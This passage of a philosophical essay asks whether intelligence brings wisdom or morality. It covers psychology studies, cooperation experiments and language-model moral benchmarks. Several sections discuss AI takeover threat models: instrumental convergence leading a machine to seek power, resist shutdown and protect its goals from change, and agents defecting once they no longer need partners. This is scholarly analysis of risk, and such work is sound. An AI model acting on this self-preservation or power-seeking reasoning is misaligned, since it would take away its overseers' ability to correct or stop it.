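Harris thinks moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. For example, a man who hates his neighbours because of a false rumour may stop hating them once he learns to check what he hears. If so, cognitive enhancement would reduce the number of people who want to commit mass murder as well as increasing the number who can. But to cancel out a hundredfold increase in ability, it would have to cut the number of would-be murderers from 80 to fewer than one, which is a lot to expect from clearer thinking.

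His other reply is more promising. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, he regards cognitive enhancement as the best defence against disaster. Suppose the authorities have a 90% chance of stopping each of the eight murderers. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If enhancement raises the authorities' chance of stopping each one to 99%, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 8%. The strength of this reply therefore depends largely on whether greater intelligence helps defenders more than attackers. It might not, because the attackers need to succeed only once.

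Persson and Savulescu haven't accepted that cognitive enhancement is enough. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that people already have the means to wipe out life on earth and that traditional moral education probably won't improve them sufficiently. They want researchers to look for genetic and other biological ways to improve people morally as well. Harris objected that such treatments would undermine moral reasoning. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu answer that effective treatments would presuppose moral reasoning.

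Other philosophers doubt that anyone could improve morality first and intelligence later. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, point out that holding back cognitive progress could also hold back the development of moral enhancement. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* argues that part of improving someone's thinking is bringing about certain moral goods. This seems right about some virtues, such as honesty with oneself about the evidence. But the argument doesn't cover everything that matters, since a poisoner can be honest with himself about which dose will kill.

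Neither side in this dispute thinks that the power to destroy is a sign of wisdom. They disagree about whether greater intelligence would make people less inclined to use that power. If Harris is right, that supports a connection between intelligence and goodness, but it is not a reason to infer wisdom from power.

### Gorillas, culture and horseshoe crabs

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide about forests, hunting and mining. Writers on AI call the corresponding worry for humanity the gorilla problem. If people control the fate of gorillas because people are more intelligent, then machines more intelligent than people might come to control the fate of humanity.

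The comparison gives some support to the first two claims but none to the third. A logger who destroys the gorillas' forest and a ranger who protects it both belong to the dominant species, so dominance can't make one wiser than the other.

Even the first claim needs qualification, because individual intelligence only partly explains human dominance. A lone person without tools wouldn't dominate a gorilla, however clever they were. Loggers have chainsaws and lorries, which no single person could invent or build from scratch. On a rival explanation, people became dominant because they cooperate and pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with earlier discoveries. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, among others, and calls this capacity for cumulative culture arguably the most distinctive feature of human general intelligence.

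The timing fits that explanation. According to Klotz, *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and took about 290,000 of those years to develop agriculture. People 50,000 years ago were presumably about as intelligent as people today, but they had far less power over other species.

This is only partly reassuring about machines. It suggests that a brilliant machine cut off from everyone else's tools and knowledge might be fairly weak. But developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and a machine that can copy itself might have plenty of partners. Intelligence also remains part of the explanation alongside culture, because learning from others and improving on what they did takes some intelligence.

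Klotz's main aim is to question whether general intelligence is good for a species in the long run. He compares *Homo sapiens* with some groups of organisms that have nothing like general intelligence:

| Group | Approximate age in years | Compared with *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria | 2.7–3.5 billion | at least 9,000 times as old |
| Nautiloids | 500 million | 1,700 times |
| Horseshoe crabs | 450 million | 1,500 times |
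| Sharks | 400 million | 1,300 times |
| Crocodilians | 250 million | 800 times |

Klotz adds that mass extinctions haven't favoured clever animals. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out. The survivors tended to be small animals that ate many kinds of food and lived in burrows or water, and palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the traits that saved them. He also cites evidence that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

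He also argues that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the survival of the species that has it, and calls this the "existential risk paradox". People went from farming to nuclear weapons in only about 10,000 years. He thinks even a machine with good goals would have the same problem, since any major ability to change the world can also cause catastrophic damage that nobody foresaw.

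Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The table compares one species with whole groups of related species, many of them extinct. It would be fairer to compare horseshoe crabs with primates, which have existed for tens of millions of years. The mass extinctions also didn't test general intelligence, because no animal alive at the time had it. Klotz concedes that a sufficiently intelligent species might be able to deflect an asteroid, which horseshoe crabs will never do. He also allows that long survival isn't the only kind of success, and that his argument is suggestive, not conclusive.

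Still, his paradox is a serious problem for anyone who treats destructive power as a sign of wisdom. The power people have gained over gorillas includes the power to wipe out humanity. If humanity did wipe itself out, the third claim would imply that people had shown wisdom by doing so.

### What one dominant species can prove

Humanity's dominance proves that a species with human-like intelligence can come to control the fate of others, but because it is only one case, it can't show how often that happens. Humans also differ from gorillas in many other ways, including language, dexterity and the size of the groups in which they cooperate. To find out how much intelligence contributed, researchers would need to compare many species that differed in intelligence and little else.

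There is also a selection effect, because only a species with something like human intelligence could ask why it became dominant. Any species that asks will therefore find that it is both intelligent and dominant. Elephants are intelligent too, but people have nearly exterminated them in many places.

A general rule is much easier to refute than to establish from the example of one species. If dominance always came from wisdom, greed or carelessness would never lead dominant people to destroy what they dominate, but this has happened many times.

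### Whether a dangerous machine would have to want power

The usual case for worrying about AI doesn't need the third claim. In outline:

1. A machine becomes capable enough to overcome human resistance.
2. Its goal gives little or no weight to people's survival.
3. People get in the way of that goal, for instance because the machine could use their land and electricity, or because they might switch it off.
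4. So the machine will probably disempower or kill them.

People can dispute any of the premises, but none of them is about wisdom. The argument would work just as well if the machine were foolish about everything except how to achieve its goal.

Many sceptics think the argument attributes a human desire to machines. In *Apocalypse A.I.*, the science writer Michael Shermer gives several reasons for doubt, including the long chain of "ifs" that a catastrophe would require and the chance that people would notice and turn the machine off. He also thinks these predictions often rest on a false analogy between human and artificial intelligence. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2015 that such predictions "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker saw no reason why a brilliant machine should want to depose its masters.

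This is a good objection to expecting a machine to seek power merely because ambitious humans do. Men who evolved to compete for status may well find it natural to imagine a machine that wants to be king, but that isn't a good reason to expect one.

The better reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. Suppose one machine's goal is to cure malaria and another's is to sell umbrellas. Neither has power as a final goal, but both would do better with more money, computers and electricity, and both would fail if somebody turned them off. For the same reason, both would protect their goals from change. A machine could therefore seek a great deal of power without any of the feelings that Pinker describes.

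Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replies similarly to another article by Shermer. People building a suburb destroy ant colonies without hating ants, because they are more powerful than the ants and want something else. Torres also rejects the suggestion that a machine without feelings couldn't want anything, and repeats Häggström's question of whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to hit its target.

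Torres quotes more of Pinker's answer than Shermer does, including the remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". This is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Pinker concludes that a clever machine needn't want to harm people, while Bostrom concludes that it needn't want to spare them. Both conclusions follow, so Pinker's point removes one reason to expect a machine to be dangerous but gives no reason to expect it to be safe.

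However, the ants are a less frightening example than Torres intends. People have destroyed countless colonies, but ants are still everywhere, because people have no use for most of the places where ants live. Indifference leads to extinction only if the more powerful party wants nearly everything, or changes the environment so much that the weaker one can't live in it. A machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would meet that condition, but one whose goal was to make a thousand might not, though it could still seek extra resources to check its count.

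### Whether conflicting goals lead to destruction

In an exchange in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Rory Svarc objects that even if machines' goals conflict with people's, it doesn't follow that machines will destroy humanity. Nation-states often have conflicting goals and seek power, yet they don't inevitably destroy one another. A state may also care at least a little about the welfare of people in other states.

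Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, whose risk estimate Svarc was criticising, are sympathetic to this but see two differences. States deter one another because each can do the other serious damage, but people may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful machine. They are also considering a period of thousands of years, over which they think nation-states run a serious risk of causing extinction too.

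Deterrence can determine whether a state gains from an attack. Suppose a state would gain 10 by seizing its neighbour's mine. If the neighbour can do 15 worth of damage in return, the state would lose 5 overall, so it doesn't attack. If the neighbour can do only 2 worth of damage, the state would still gain 8.

Now suppose the attack would harm the neighbour's people by 100, and the state gives their suffering a tenth of the weight it gives its own. That subtracts another 10, so the state decides not to attack. This is Svarc's point, and it explains how a tiny country can live safely beside a large one. But if the mine were worth 1,000, the same concern would no longer protect the neighbour. A superintelligent machine might gain a great deal from the resources people use, so a little concern for people might not be enough to protect them.

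Cappelen and colleagues concede that researchers are still investigating exactly how strong the case for instrumental convergence is. They cite work by Gallow which finds that some of the traditional arguments may fail if nobody knows anything about the machine's goals. They think the argument becomes stronger if people treat machines badly, for example by constantly destroying them and replacing them with better models. They therefore ask separately how likely a machine is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. If these probabilities were 50%, 40% and 20%, this route alone would add 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points, to the risk.

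These three numbers are invented, but Cappelen and colleagues don't need large ones. They treat instrumental convergence as one of several reasons to think machines are less likely to share human values, not as proof of catastrophe. Svarc's objection is a much bigger problem for people who think destruction is nearly certain.

Machines might also deter one another. In a reply to Dung, Cappelen and colleagues consider a world with many superintelligent machines, some of which care about people. If half of them do, and all bargain peacefully, people might end up with about half of the resources. A world with a single machine would give people an even chance of everything or nothing, which most people would consider worse. But the machines might fight instead of bargaining, and the ones that care about people might be weaker. Even if neither is true, the hostile machines might find it easy to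 kill everyone before the others could stop them.

### Destroying people without surpassing them

Xie's article distinguishes being able to destroy humanity from being superior to it. He argues that AI has instrumental rationality, the ability to find means, but lacks value rationality, the ability to judge which ends are worth pursuing, so he thinks it could destroy humanity but never replace it. He compares AI to a stone axe, which people use for their own purposes, and to atomic weapons, which became powerful enough to fear. In his view, the danger comes from people who misuse AI, not from any will of its own.

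This puts him close to Bradley and Russell, who feared what unwise people would do with powerful tools. His distinction also explains why the third claim is wrong. Destroying humanity might require only very effective means, while wisdom also requires good judgement about ends.

Xie is less convincing when he uses the distinction to rule out danger from the machine itself. Unlike a stone axe, a machine that plans can choose means that its owner never thought of. If an owner tells such a machine to end a disease as quickly as possible, and it kills everyone who has the disease, nobody has misused it in the ordinary sense and it hasn't developed a will of its own. It has found an effective means to an end without judging whether the means was acceptable. On his own account, a machine without value rationality couldn't make that judgement.

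Xie also supports his view with a long list of things he says AI can't do, such as transferring knowledge to new situations or affecting anything outside the virtual world. Much of this list is out of date, since developers now give language models tools that let them run programs and act on other people's computers. If machines keep gaining abilities while still lacking value rationality, his premise becomes a reason to worry more about them.

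## Studies of intelligence, wisdom and moral conduct in people

Finding effective means and judging which ends are worth pursuing could be different abilities in theory but still be correlated in practice. Psychologists can check this in people by testing whether those who reason better are also wiser and whether they treat others better.

### How psychologists score wisdom

The best-known test is the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Paul Baltes and his colleagues developed at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. They thought of wisdom as expertise about life. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2022), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, describe how the test works. A participant hears about a difficult situation, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away, and thinks aloud about what one could consider and do. Trained raters then score the answer on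 five criteria. The remarks in the last column are invented, to show what might earn credit:

| Criterion | What raters look for | A remark that might count |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Knowledge of human nature, development and relationships | "At fifteen, a first love often feels permanent." |
| Procedural knowledge | Ways of giving advice and handling decisions | "I'd ask what she hopes marriage will change before I argued with her." |
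| Life-span contextualism | Awareness of culture, history and stage of life | "She may be trying to get away from a violent home." |
| Value relativism | Tolerance of other people's values | "Her family may see early marriage very differently from mine." |
| Uncertainty | Recognising what one can't know, and coping with it | "Nobody knows how she'll feel in three years, so perhaps she could wait." |

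Someone who answers only that fifteen is too young would score badly, even though most people would agree. Raters judge how a person thinks about the problem, because problems like this have no agreed solution. This design is sensible, but it means that a fluent person could score well by mentioning all the right considerations and still recommend something foolish.

Igor Grossmann's wise-reasoning task uses longer stories. Participants read a newspaper article about a conflict in society, or a letter to an advice column about a personal quarrel, and say how they think the dispute will develop and why. Raters look for six things in the answers: taking the perspectives of the people involved, expecting change, considering several possible outcomes, admitting the limits of one's knowledge, seeking compromise and seeking a resolution.

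Other researchers use questionnaires. In one, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale, people recall a difficult conflict with a close friend and then rate 21 statements about how they handled it, such as whether they put themselves in the friend's shoes. Questionnaires are much cheaper than interviews, but wise people know their own limitations, so they may rate themselves lower than foolish people do.

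### Wisdom scores and intelligence scores

Dong and colleagues combined the results of 16 articles and unpublished projects that measured both wisdom and intelligence. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are 0 when two scores have no linear relationship. Squaring a correlation gives the shared variance, the proportion of the variation in one score that the other can account for.

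| Comparison | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| All wisdom measures and all intelligence tests | 0.115 | 1.3% |
| Berlin wisdom paradigm and intelligence | 0.224 | 5.0% |
| Grossmann's wise-reasoning task and intelligence | 0.046 | 0.2% |
| Wisdom questionnaires and intelligence | 0.034 | 0.1% |
| Wisdom and crystallised intelligence | 0.213 | 4.5% |
| Wisdom and fluid intelligence | 0.065 | 0.4% |

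The figures for Grossmann's task and the questionnaires are too small to distinguish from zero. Even the Berlin figure is modest. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone more intelligent than 84% of people would be expected to score higher than about 59% of them on the Berlin test. *How Wisdom Emerges from Intellectual Development* gives a higher correlation between the two kinds of ability, about 0.3, but this still means they share only 9% of their variance.

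The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger than these figures, because measurement error makes correlations look smaller. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no measurement error. If the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.8 and the Berlin test 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.224 ÷ √0.48, or about 0.32. The shared variance is then about 10%, twice the uncorrected figure, but the two tests would still measure mostly different things.

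A bigger worry is that the wisdom tests correlate only weakly with each other, usually between 0.20 and 0.40 according to Dong and colleagues. At the bottom of that range, two wisdom tests correlate no more strongly than the Berlin test does with an intelligence test. Some of the tests may not measure wisdom very well, and a bad test of wisdom would fail to correlate with intelligence even if wisdom and intelligence were the same thing.

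The last two rows of the table, on fluid and crystallised intelligence, are more informative. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the next item in a series of letters. Crystallised intelligence is what a person has learned, and is often measured with vocabulary tests. Wisdom has a much weaker correlation with fluid intelligence than with crystallised intelligence. The opposite would be expected if wisdom were mainly skill at logic, because fluid intelligence is closer to logical reasoning. *Wisdom and fluid intelligence are dissociable in healthy older adults* (2021) reached the conclusion in its title from a sample of 141 people with an average age of 76.

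Part of the correlation between wise reasoning and crystallised intelligence may come from fluency. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, people with more crystallised ability scored higher on wise reasoning, but so did people who used more words, even after the researchers allowed for ability. An articulate person who talks at length will probably mention more points of view than a quiet person who has thought of just as many.

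### Whether wisdom still requires intelligence

A low correlation doesn't show that people can be wise without being intelligent. Glück and Scherpf (2022), in *Intelligence and wisdom: Age-related differences and nonlinear relationships*, tested whether intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for wisdom. If so, a scatter plot of the two scores will look like a triangle, because people with low intelligence will all have low wisdom scores, while people with high intelligence will have wisdom scores ranging from low to high.

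In one study, 318 people in three age groups between 15 and 70 took the Berlin test. Crystallised intelligence was necessary for a high score in every group. Fluid intelligence was necessary only for the adolescents and younger adults, and only up to a certain level. In a second study, of 155 people aged 23 to 90, crystallised intelligence was again necessary but not sufficient for doing well on tests that raters scored.

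An invented example shows how this fits with the low correlations. Suppose 100 people know enough about life to be wise and 100 people don't. Only 10 people in the first group are wise, and nobody in the second group is. The correlation between having the knowledge and being wise is then about 0.23, almost exactly the Berlin figure, even though nobody is wise without the knowledge. A correlation of this size therefore doesn't show that intelligence hardly matters, but we also can't assume that an intelligent person is wise, since 90 of the 100 knowledgeable people aren't.

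The test itself might create some of this necessity. A grandmother with a small vocabulary who calms every quarrel in her family may be very wise, but she would struggle to get a high score from the raters.

These studies are strong evidence against the popular belief that the best reasoners are the wisest people. They are weaker evidence against the philosophical view that wisdom is logical reasoning, because intelligence tests measure only some kinds of reasoning, mostly on short problems with one right answer. A modern Stoic could still say that considering how a quarrel looks to each side is a kind of reasoning these tests don't measure.

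### A definition with morality built in

In July 2019, a group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto to agree on what they were studying. Grossmann and his colleagues published the result, the common wisdom model, in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). In *A Theory of Wisdom Needs Theory of Mind* (2020), Lees and Young call the model's two parts perspectival metacognition and moral aspirations.

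Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. In this model it includes considering several perspectives, balancing and integrating them, fitting a solution to its context and being humble about what one knows. The moral aspirations are to balance one's own interests with other people's, pursue the truth, and recognise a shared humanity with people inside and outside one's own group.

The obvious objection to this model, as to Grossmann's own definition, is that it rules out a wise but wicked person in advance. A mediator might understand both sides of a strike, know the limits of her own knowledge and adapt skilfully as the talks change, but use these abilities to trick the workers into a bad deal. She has the first part of the model but not the second, so by definition she isn't wise, and no experiment could show otherwise. Researchers who reported that wise people care about others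 would only be repeating their definition.

The model's developers know of this difficulty. One of them, Howard Nusbaum, discussed whether wisdom could be evil in *Episode 29* of the podcast On Wisdom. Grossmann, Weststrate and colleagues (2020) replied to commentaries on the model in *A common model is essential for a cumulative science of wisdom*, where they set out to clarify what morality means for wisdom and how the model's two parts are related.

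The objection seems right about goodness. It matters much less to the question of whether wisdom is the same as reasoning ability, because researchers can study the metacognitive part of wisdom without the moral part. Grossmann's task comes fairly close to this, though its raters also give credit for seeking compromise. Of the three rater-scored wisdom tests in the meta-analysis, it has the weakest correlation with intelligence. So the finding that wisdom scores differ from intelligence scores doesn't depend on including morality in the definition of wisdom.

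### People who reason well and decide badly

Dong and colleagues point out that tests like the Berlin paradigm probably measure how wise people can be when they try hard, rather than how wise they usually are. A man might give a thoughtful answer about the girl who wants to marry but still shout at his own daughter at home.

Some patients with brain injuries show a more extreme gap between reasoning and conduct. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, can score normally on reasoning tests but make very bad decisions in their own lives. Allen and Wallach's patient, who couldn't choose between two appointment dates, had a similar difficulty. He could presumably have kept comparing the dates, but he had no feeling that one of them was good enough.

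These cases suggest that good decisions require something reasoning tests don't measure, plausibly feelings about the options. But someone who thinks wisdom is reasoning could answer that the injury damages a kind of reasoning the tests miss, such as learning from past losses. What is missing also needn't be goodness, since a person who can't settle on a date for an appointment may be just as kind as before the injury.

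### Whether wise answers go with concern for others

Defining wisdom without morality lets researchers ask whether people who score high on wisdom also care more about others, and the answer depends on who does the scoring.

In *How to measure wisdom*, scores on three wisdom questionnaires correlated with empathy at between 0.26 and 0.39, but the correlation for the Berlin test was −0.01. Dong and colleagues found a similar difference for agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism. Its correlation was 0.28 with wisdom questionnaires and 0.04 with tests that raters score. In *Wisdom and value orientations*, people who valued benevolence more scored higher on only two of the six wisdom measures.

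People who describe themselves as wise also tend to describe themselves as kind, but people whose answers others judge to be wise don't seem to be noticeably kinder than average. The first result is partly due to the questionnaires, some of which ask about compassion. According to *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, concern for others is part of the definition of wisdom behind the widely used Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale.

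People may also exaggerate their virtues on every questionnaire they fill in. Dong and colleagues looked for signs of this and concluded that it couldn't fully explain the link with agreeableness, though they recommend caution because few studies had the necessary data. They were also surprised to find no negative correlation between wisdom and narcissism, but they had only four samples, which is too few to conclude much.

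The Berlin test result is some evidence that people can be good at thinking about life's problems without being especially caring, but none of these comparisons involved observing how people treated others.

### Intelligence and cooperation

Economists have watched people's behaviour more directly, by paying them to play games in which they can cooperate or take advantage of each other. In Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, the main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each earns the following number of points:

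| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

A player always earns more in the current round by defecting, but if both players defect, they earn about half as much as if both cooperate. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

Suppose a player's partner will cooperate until the player defects, and will then defect for the rest of the game. If the player always cooperates, she can expect 48 points in each of the four rounds, or 192 in all. If she defects from the start, she gets 50 points in the first round and 25 in each of the remaining three, or 125 in all. Defecting gains her 2 points in the first round but loses her 69 over the next three.

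In a working-paper version, Proto and colleagues report that 792 University of Warwick students took part in their experiments. In the sessions that tested the effect of intelligence, the students first took a test in which they completed visual patterns. Two days later, they played for 45 minutes against a series of partners. Without telling them, the researchers had put the higher scorers in some sessions and the lower scorers in others.

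Both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. By the last five games, fewer than 5% of the high scorers followed a strategy of always defecting, compared with 44% of the low scorers, which is a very large difference for a study of intelligence and social behaviour.

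The low scorers differed mainly in being more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. After a partner's defection, the high scorers were if anything slightly quicker to defect in return, which taught partners that defecting would not benefit them.

If that explanation is right, intelligence should matter only when people are tempted to give up a long-term gain for a short-term one. Proto and colleagues tested this with a stag hunt, a game in which a player who expects her partner to cooperate gains nothing by doing otherwise. Both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so.

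Less intelligent players also seem to have benefited from playing with more intelligent ones. In sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose over time in both groups. The high scorers earned more at first, but the two groups' earnings converged by the end, so the high scorers don't seem to have been exploiting the low scorers. Low scorers who played only with each other earned roughly 3 points less per round than they would have in a mixed session.

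### Whether the cooperation was kindness

Self-interest can explain most of this. The more intelligent students didn't cooperate more from the first round, as they should have if they were simply nicer. They were also no more likely than the others to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice.

Proto and colleagues tested this more directly by reducing the chance of another round from 75% to 50%. A player then has less to gain from building up trust. Suppose she must choose between defecting throughout and cooperating for as long as her partner does, and her partner will do one or the other too:

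| Chance of another round | Gain from cooperating if the partner reciprocates | Loss from cooperating if the partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 192 − 125 = 67 | 100 − 87 = 13 |
| 50% | 96 − 75 = 21 | 50 − 37 = 13 |

If she thinks there is a 25% chance that her partner will reciprocate, she should cooperate in the longer game, where her expected gain is 0.25 × 67 − 0.75 × 13 = 7 points. In the shorter game, the same calculation gives an expected loss of 4.5 points, so she should defect.

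Intelligent students behaved much as this reasoning implies they should. In the shorter game, cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers, where it rose. Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people "are not unconditional cooperators". Groups of more agreeable students cooperated about 10% more in the first round, before they had any experience of their partners, but this advantage faded. Intelligence helped later, as the players learned which choices earned more.

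An older experiment is harder to explain by self-interest. Proto and colleagues describe a trust game by Burks and colleagues, in which one player decides how much money to send to another, who then decides how much to send back. They play only once, so a purely selfish second player would return nothing, and a first player who expected this would send nothing. Yet more intelligent people sent more. As second players, they returned more than others did to a generous partner and less to a stingy one.

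Perhaps they thought this was fair, or were following a habit that serves them well in ordinary life, where people usually meet again. Either way, rewarding generosity isn't the same as goodness, because someone who only returns favours has no reason to help a stranger who can't do anything for them.

The students in the main experiment also didn't know how intelligent their partners were. In Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, some players did know, and this made cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma harder. The more intelligent players trusted partners of lower ability less. The study also included a game in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different way of doing it. The more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred when the difference between the two outcomes was small,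 but gave way when it was large.

This result is a good reason not to assume that greater intelligence makes someone a good partner for the less intelligent. But it doesn't prove ruthlessness, since the same people conceded when more was at stake. The differences in ability between the players were also fairly small compared with the gap that people imagine between themselves and a superintelligent machine.

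### Crime, schooling and getting caught

Criminal records might be better evidence of bad conduct than points in a game. On average, convicted offenders score lower on intelligence tests than people without convictions. Intelligence might make people more law-abiding, but there are several other possible explanations.

Intelligent criminals may be better at avoiding the police. Suppose 100 people commit burglary in each of two groups of 1,000, one with high intelligence scores and one with low scores. If the police catch 20 of the high-scoring burglars and 40 of the low-scoring ones, the low scorers will have twice as many convictions, although burglary is equally common in both groups. Researchers can ask people in confidence about crimes they weren't caught for, but some may not answer truthfully.

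Schooling and social class also complicate the comparison. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, participants who hadn't been to college scored 1.4 standard deviations (about 21 IQ points) lower on crystallised ability than those with postgraduate degrees, and 0.75 standard deviations lower on fluid ability. Comparing high and low scorers therefore largely means comparing people with different educations, and probably different jobs, incomes and neighbourhoods.

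Comparing brothers who grew up together would remove some of these differences. But suppose the brother with the higher score does well at school, becomes an accountant and never steals a phone. He can afford a phone, and a conviction would end his career. His intelligence may have kept him out of trouble by changing what he had to gain and lose. His clean record is therefore weak evidence of good character, since he might still steal from his clients if he found a safe way to do it.

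The cooperation experiments avoid much of this. All the participants were students at one university, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups were reasonably similar in other respects, and the researchers recorded every defection. But the wrongdoing they measured, betraying a stranger for 2 points, is very mild.

### Knowing what is right

*Intelligence and Moral Development*, a review of research on the subject, argues that knowing the relevant moral rules isn't enough to make someone behave well. A person also has to notice what is ethically important about a situation, think of different ways to respond, and carry out the best one. This is close to what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom.

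A manager who knows that bullying is wrong may still fail to notice that her jokes are making a new employee miserable. She may notice but not think of anything to do except stop talking to him. Or she may decide to apologise and then lose her nerve. Greater intelligence would probably help her think of a better response, and perhaps help her notice his misery, but it is less clear that it would give her the courage to apologise.

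Psychopathy raises a different possibility, that someone notices everything but doesn't care. The research Myers and Everett cite suggests that such a person can be highly intelligent, even if psychopathic people are less intelligent than others on average.

### What these studies can show about agents with a different origin

The participants in these studies were all human, and most lived in rich Western countries. Human intelligence and social motives evolved together, in groups whose members depended on one another for food, protection and help with children, so even the least agreeable students at Warwick probably grew up wanting someone's approval.

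This is why Myers and Everett accept that a link between intelligence and morality in people might not carry over to machines. People with longer legs tend to have longer arms because the same growth process produces both. A crane isn't produced by that process, so it can be taller than any person without having legs.

Discouraging results from people may not carry over to machines either. Wisdom and intelligence are only weakly connected in people, but the connection could be stronger in machines, since developers might train both abilities together.

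The reasoning behind the cooperation experiments is easier to apply to machines, because it depends on the points and the chance of another round, not on the players' origins. Any agent that wants points and can plan ahead has a reason to cooperate with a partner who will reward it. But by the same reasoning, it should defect once it no longer needs its partner. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma know they are in the last round, each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. A person might still cooperate out of decency or habit, but the payoffs don't give a machine either motive.

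## Experiments on capability and moral conduct in AI models

Developers first pretrain a language model by making it predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. They then train it further to behave as they want, for example by giving it sample answers to imitate and rewarding answers that people rate highly.

Either stage could affect how a model does on a moral test, so it is hard to tell whether capability itself improves a model morally. The results also depend heavily on whether researchers ask a model what is right or observe what it does.

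### Agreement with people's moral judgements

In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world made roughly 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. One group might be younger, larger or crossing the road legally, for example. Researchers have since given language models the same kind of dilemma and measured how closely the models' choices resemble people's.

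They calculate how much each of nine factors affects the choice. If a model saves the younger group 75% of the time and the older group 25% of the time, its score for age is 0.5, which is about the human average. They then combine the nine differences between the model and people into a single distance. A model that differed from people by 0.3 on one factor and 0.4 on another, and matched them on the rest, would have a distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

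Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared the moral judgments of 75 versions of language models with those of people. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters was 21% closer to people. At that rate, a model would need about 1,000 times as many parameters to halve the distance. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Reasoning models were closer to people than other models of the same size, especially among the smaller ones.

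*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compared 52 models and also found that, among open models, the larger ones made moral judgments closer to people's.

But a model whose judgements are closer to people's isn't always better. The average participant preferred to save people of high social status, so a model that valued an executive and a homeless man equally would be further from human judgement. GPT-4's distance also increased because it saved humans over pets, and larger groups over smaller ones, more consistently than people did. Takemoto points out that the participants were mostly Western and that the distance measures agreement with their average preference, not with a universal moral standard. The results show that larger models match one set of human preferences better, which is part of moral competence, but they don't show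 that any of these models would care about the people in a real crash.

### Whether capability or training produces the agreement

Takemoto's results can't rule out Myers and Everett's view that developers' safety work largely explains the agreement. Wherever possible, the study used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, because models without this training often give unreliable answers.

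If training methods had improved, newer models should have been closer to people than older ones of the same size, but Takemoto found that they weren't. However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and release date is a poor measure of how much safety training a model received, since that can vary widely between companies.

Within the DeepSeek, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, larger models tended to agree more with people. This is better evidence that size matters, because a developer probably gives the small and large versions of a model similar safety training. The larger version might still learn more from that training, in which case the agreement would come from capability and training together.

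Other results suggest that training can change a model's judgements without much change in its capability. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured a car's passengers over pedestrians, with a score of 0.7. A later version favoured pedestrians by the same amount, while people favour them by only about 0.1. The model's capability presumably hadn't increased enough to explain the reversal.

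Updates didn't reliably bring models' judgements closer to people's, though. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet moved closer between versions 3 and 3.5, while Claude Haiku moved further away. Developers probably didn't train these models with car crashes in mind, so the judgements may be side effects of training for other purposes.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

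Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Safetywashing* that many AI safety tests mostly measure general capability. If so, a company could present a more capable model as a safer one, which they call "safetywashing".

They started with 12 ordinary tests of subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They put all the scores on the same scale and found the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results of 26 chat models. For each safety test, they then ranked the models by capability and by their results on that test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. If two rankings of four models differed only in the order of the top two, for example, the correlation would be 0.8.

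| What a high score means | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Committing fewer ethical violations in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.53 |
| Not repeating whatever answer the user prefers | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
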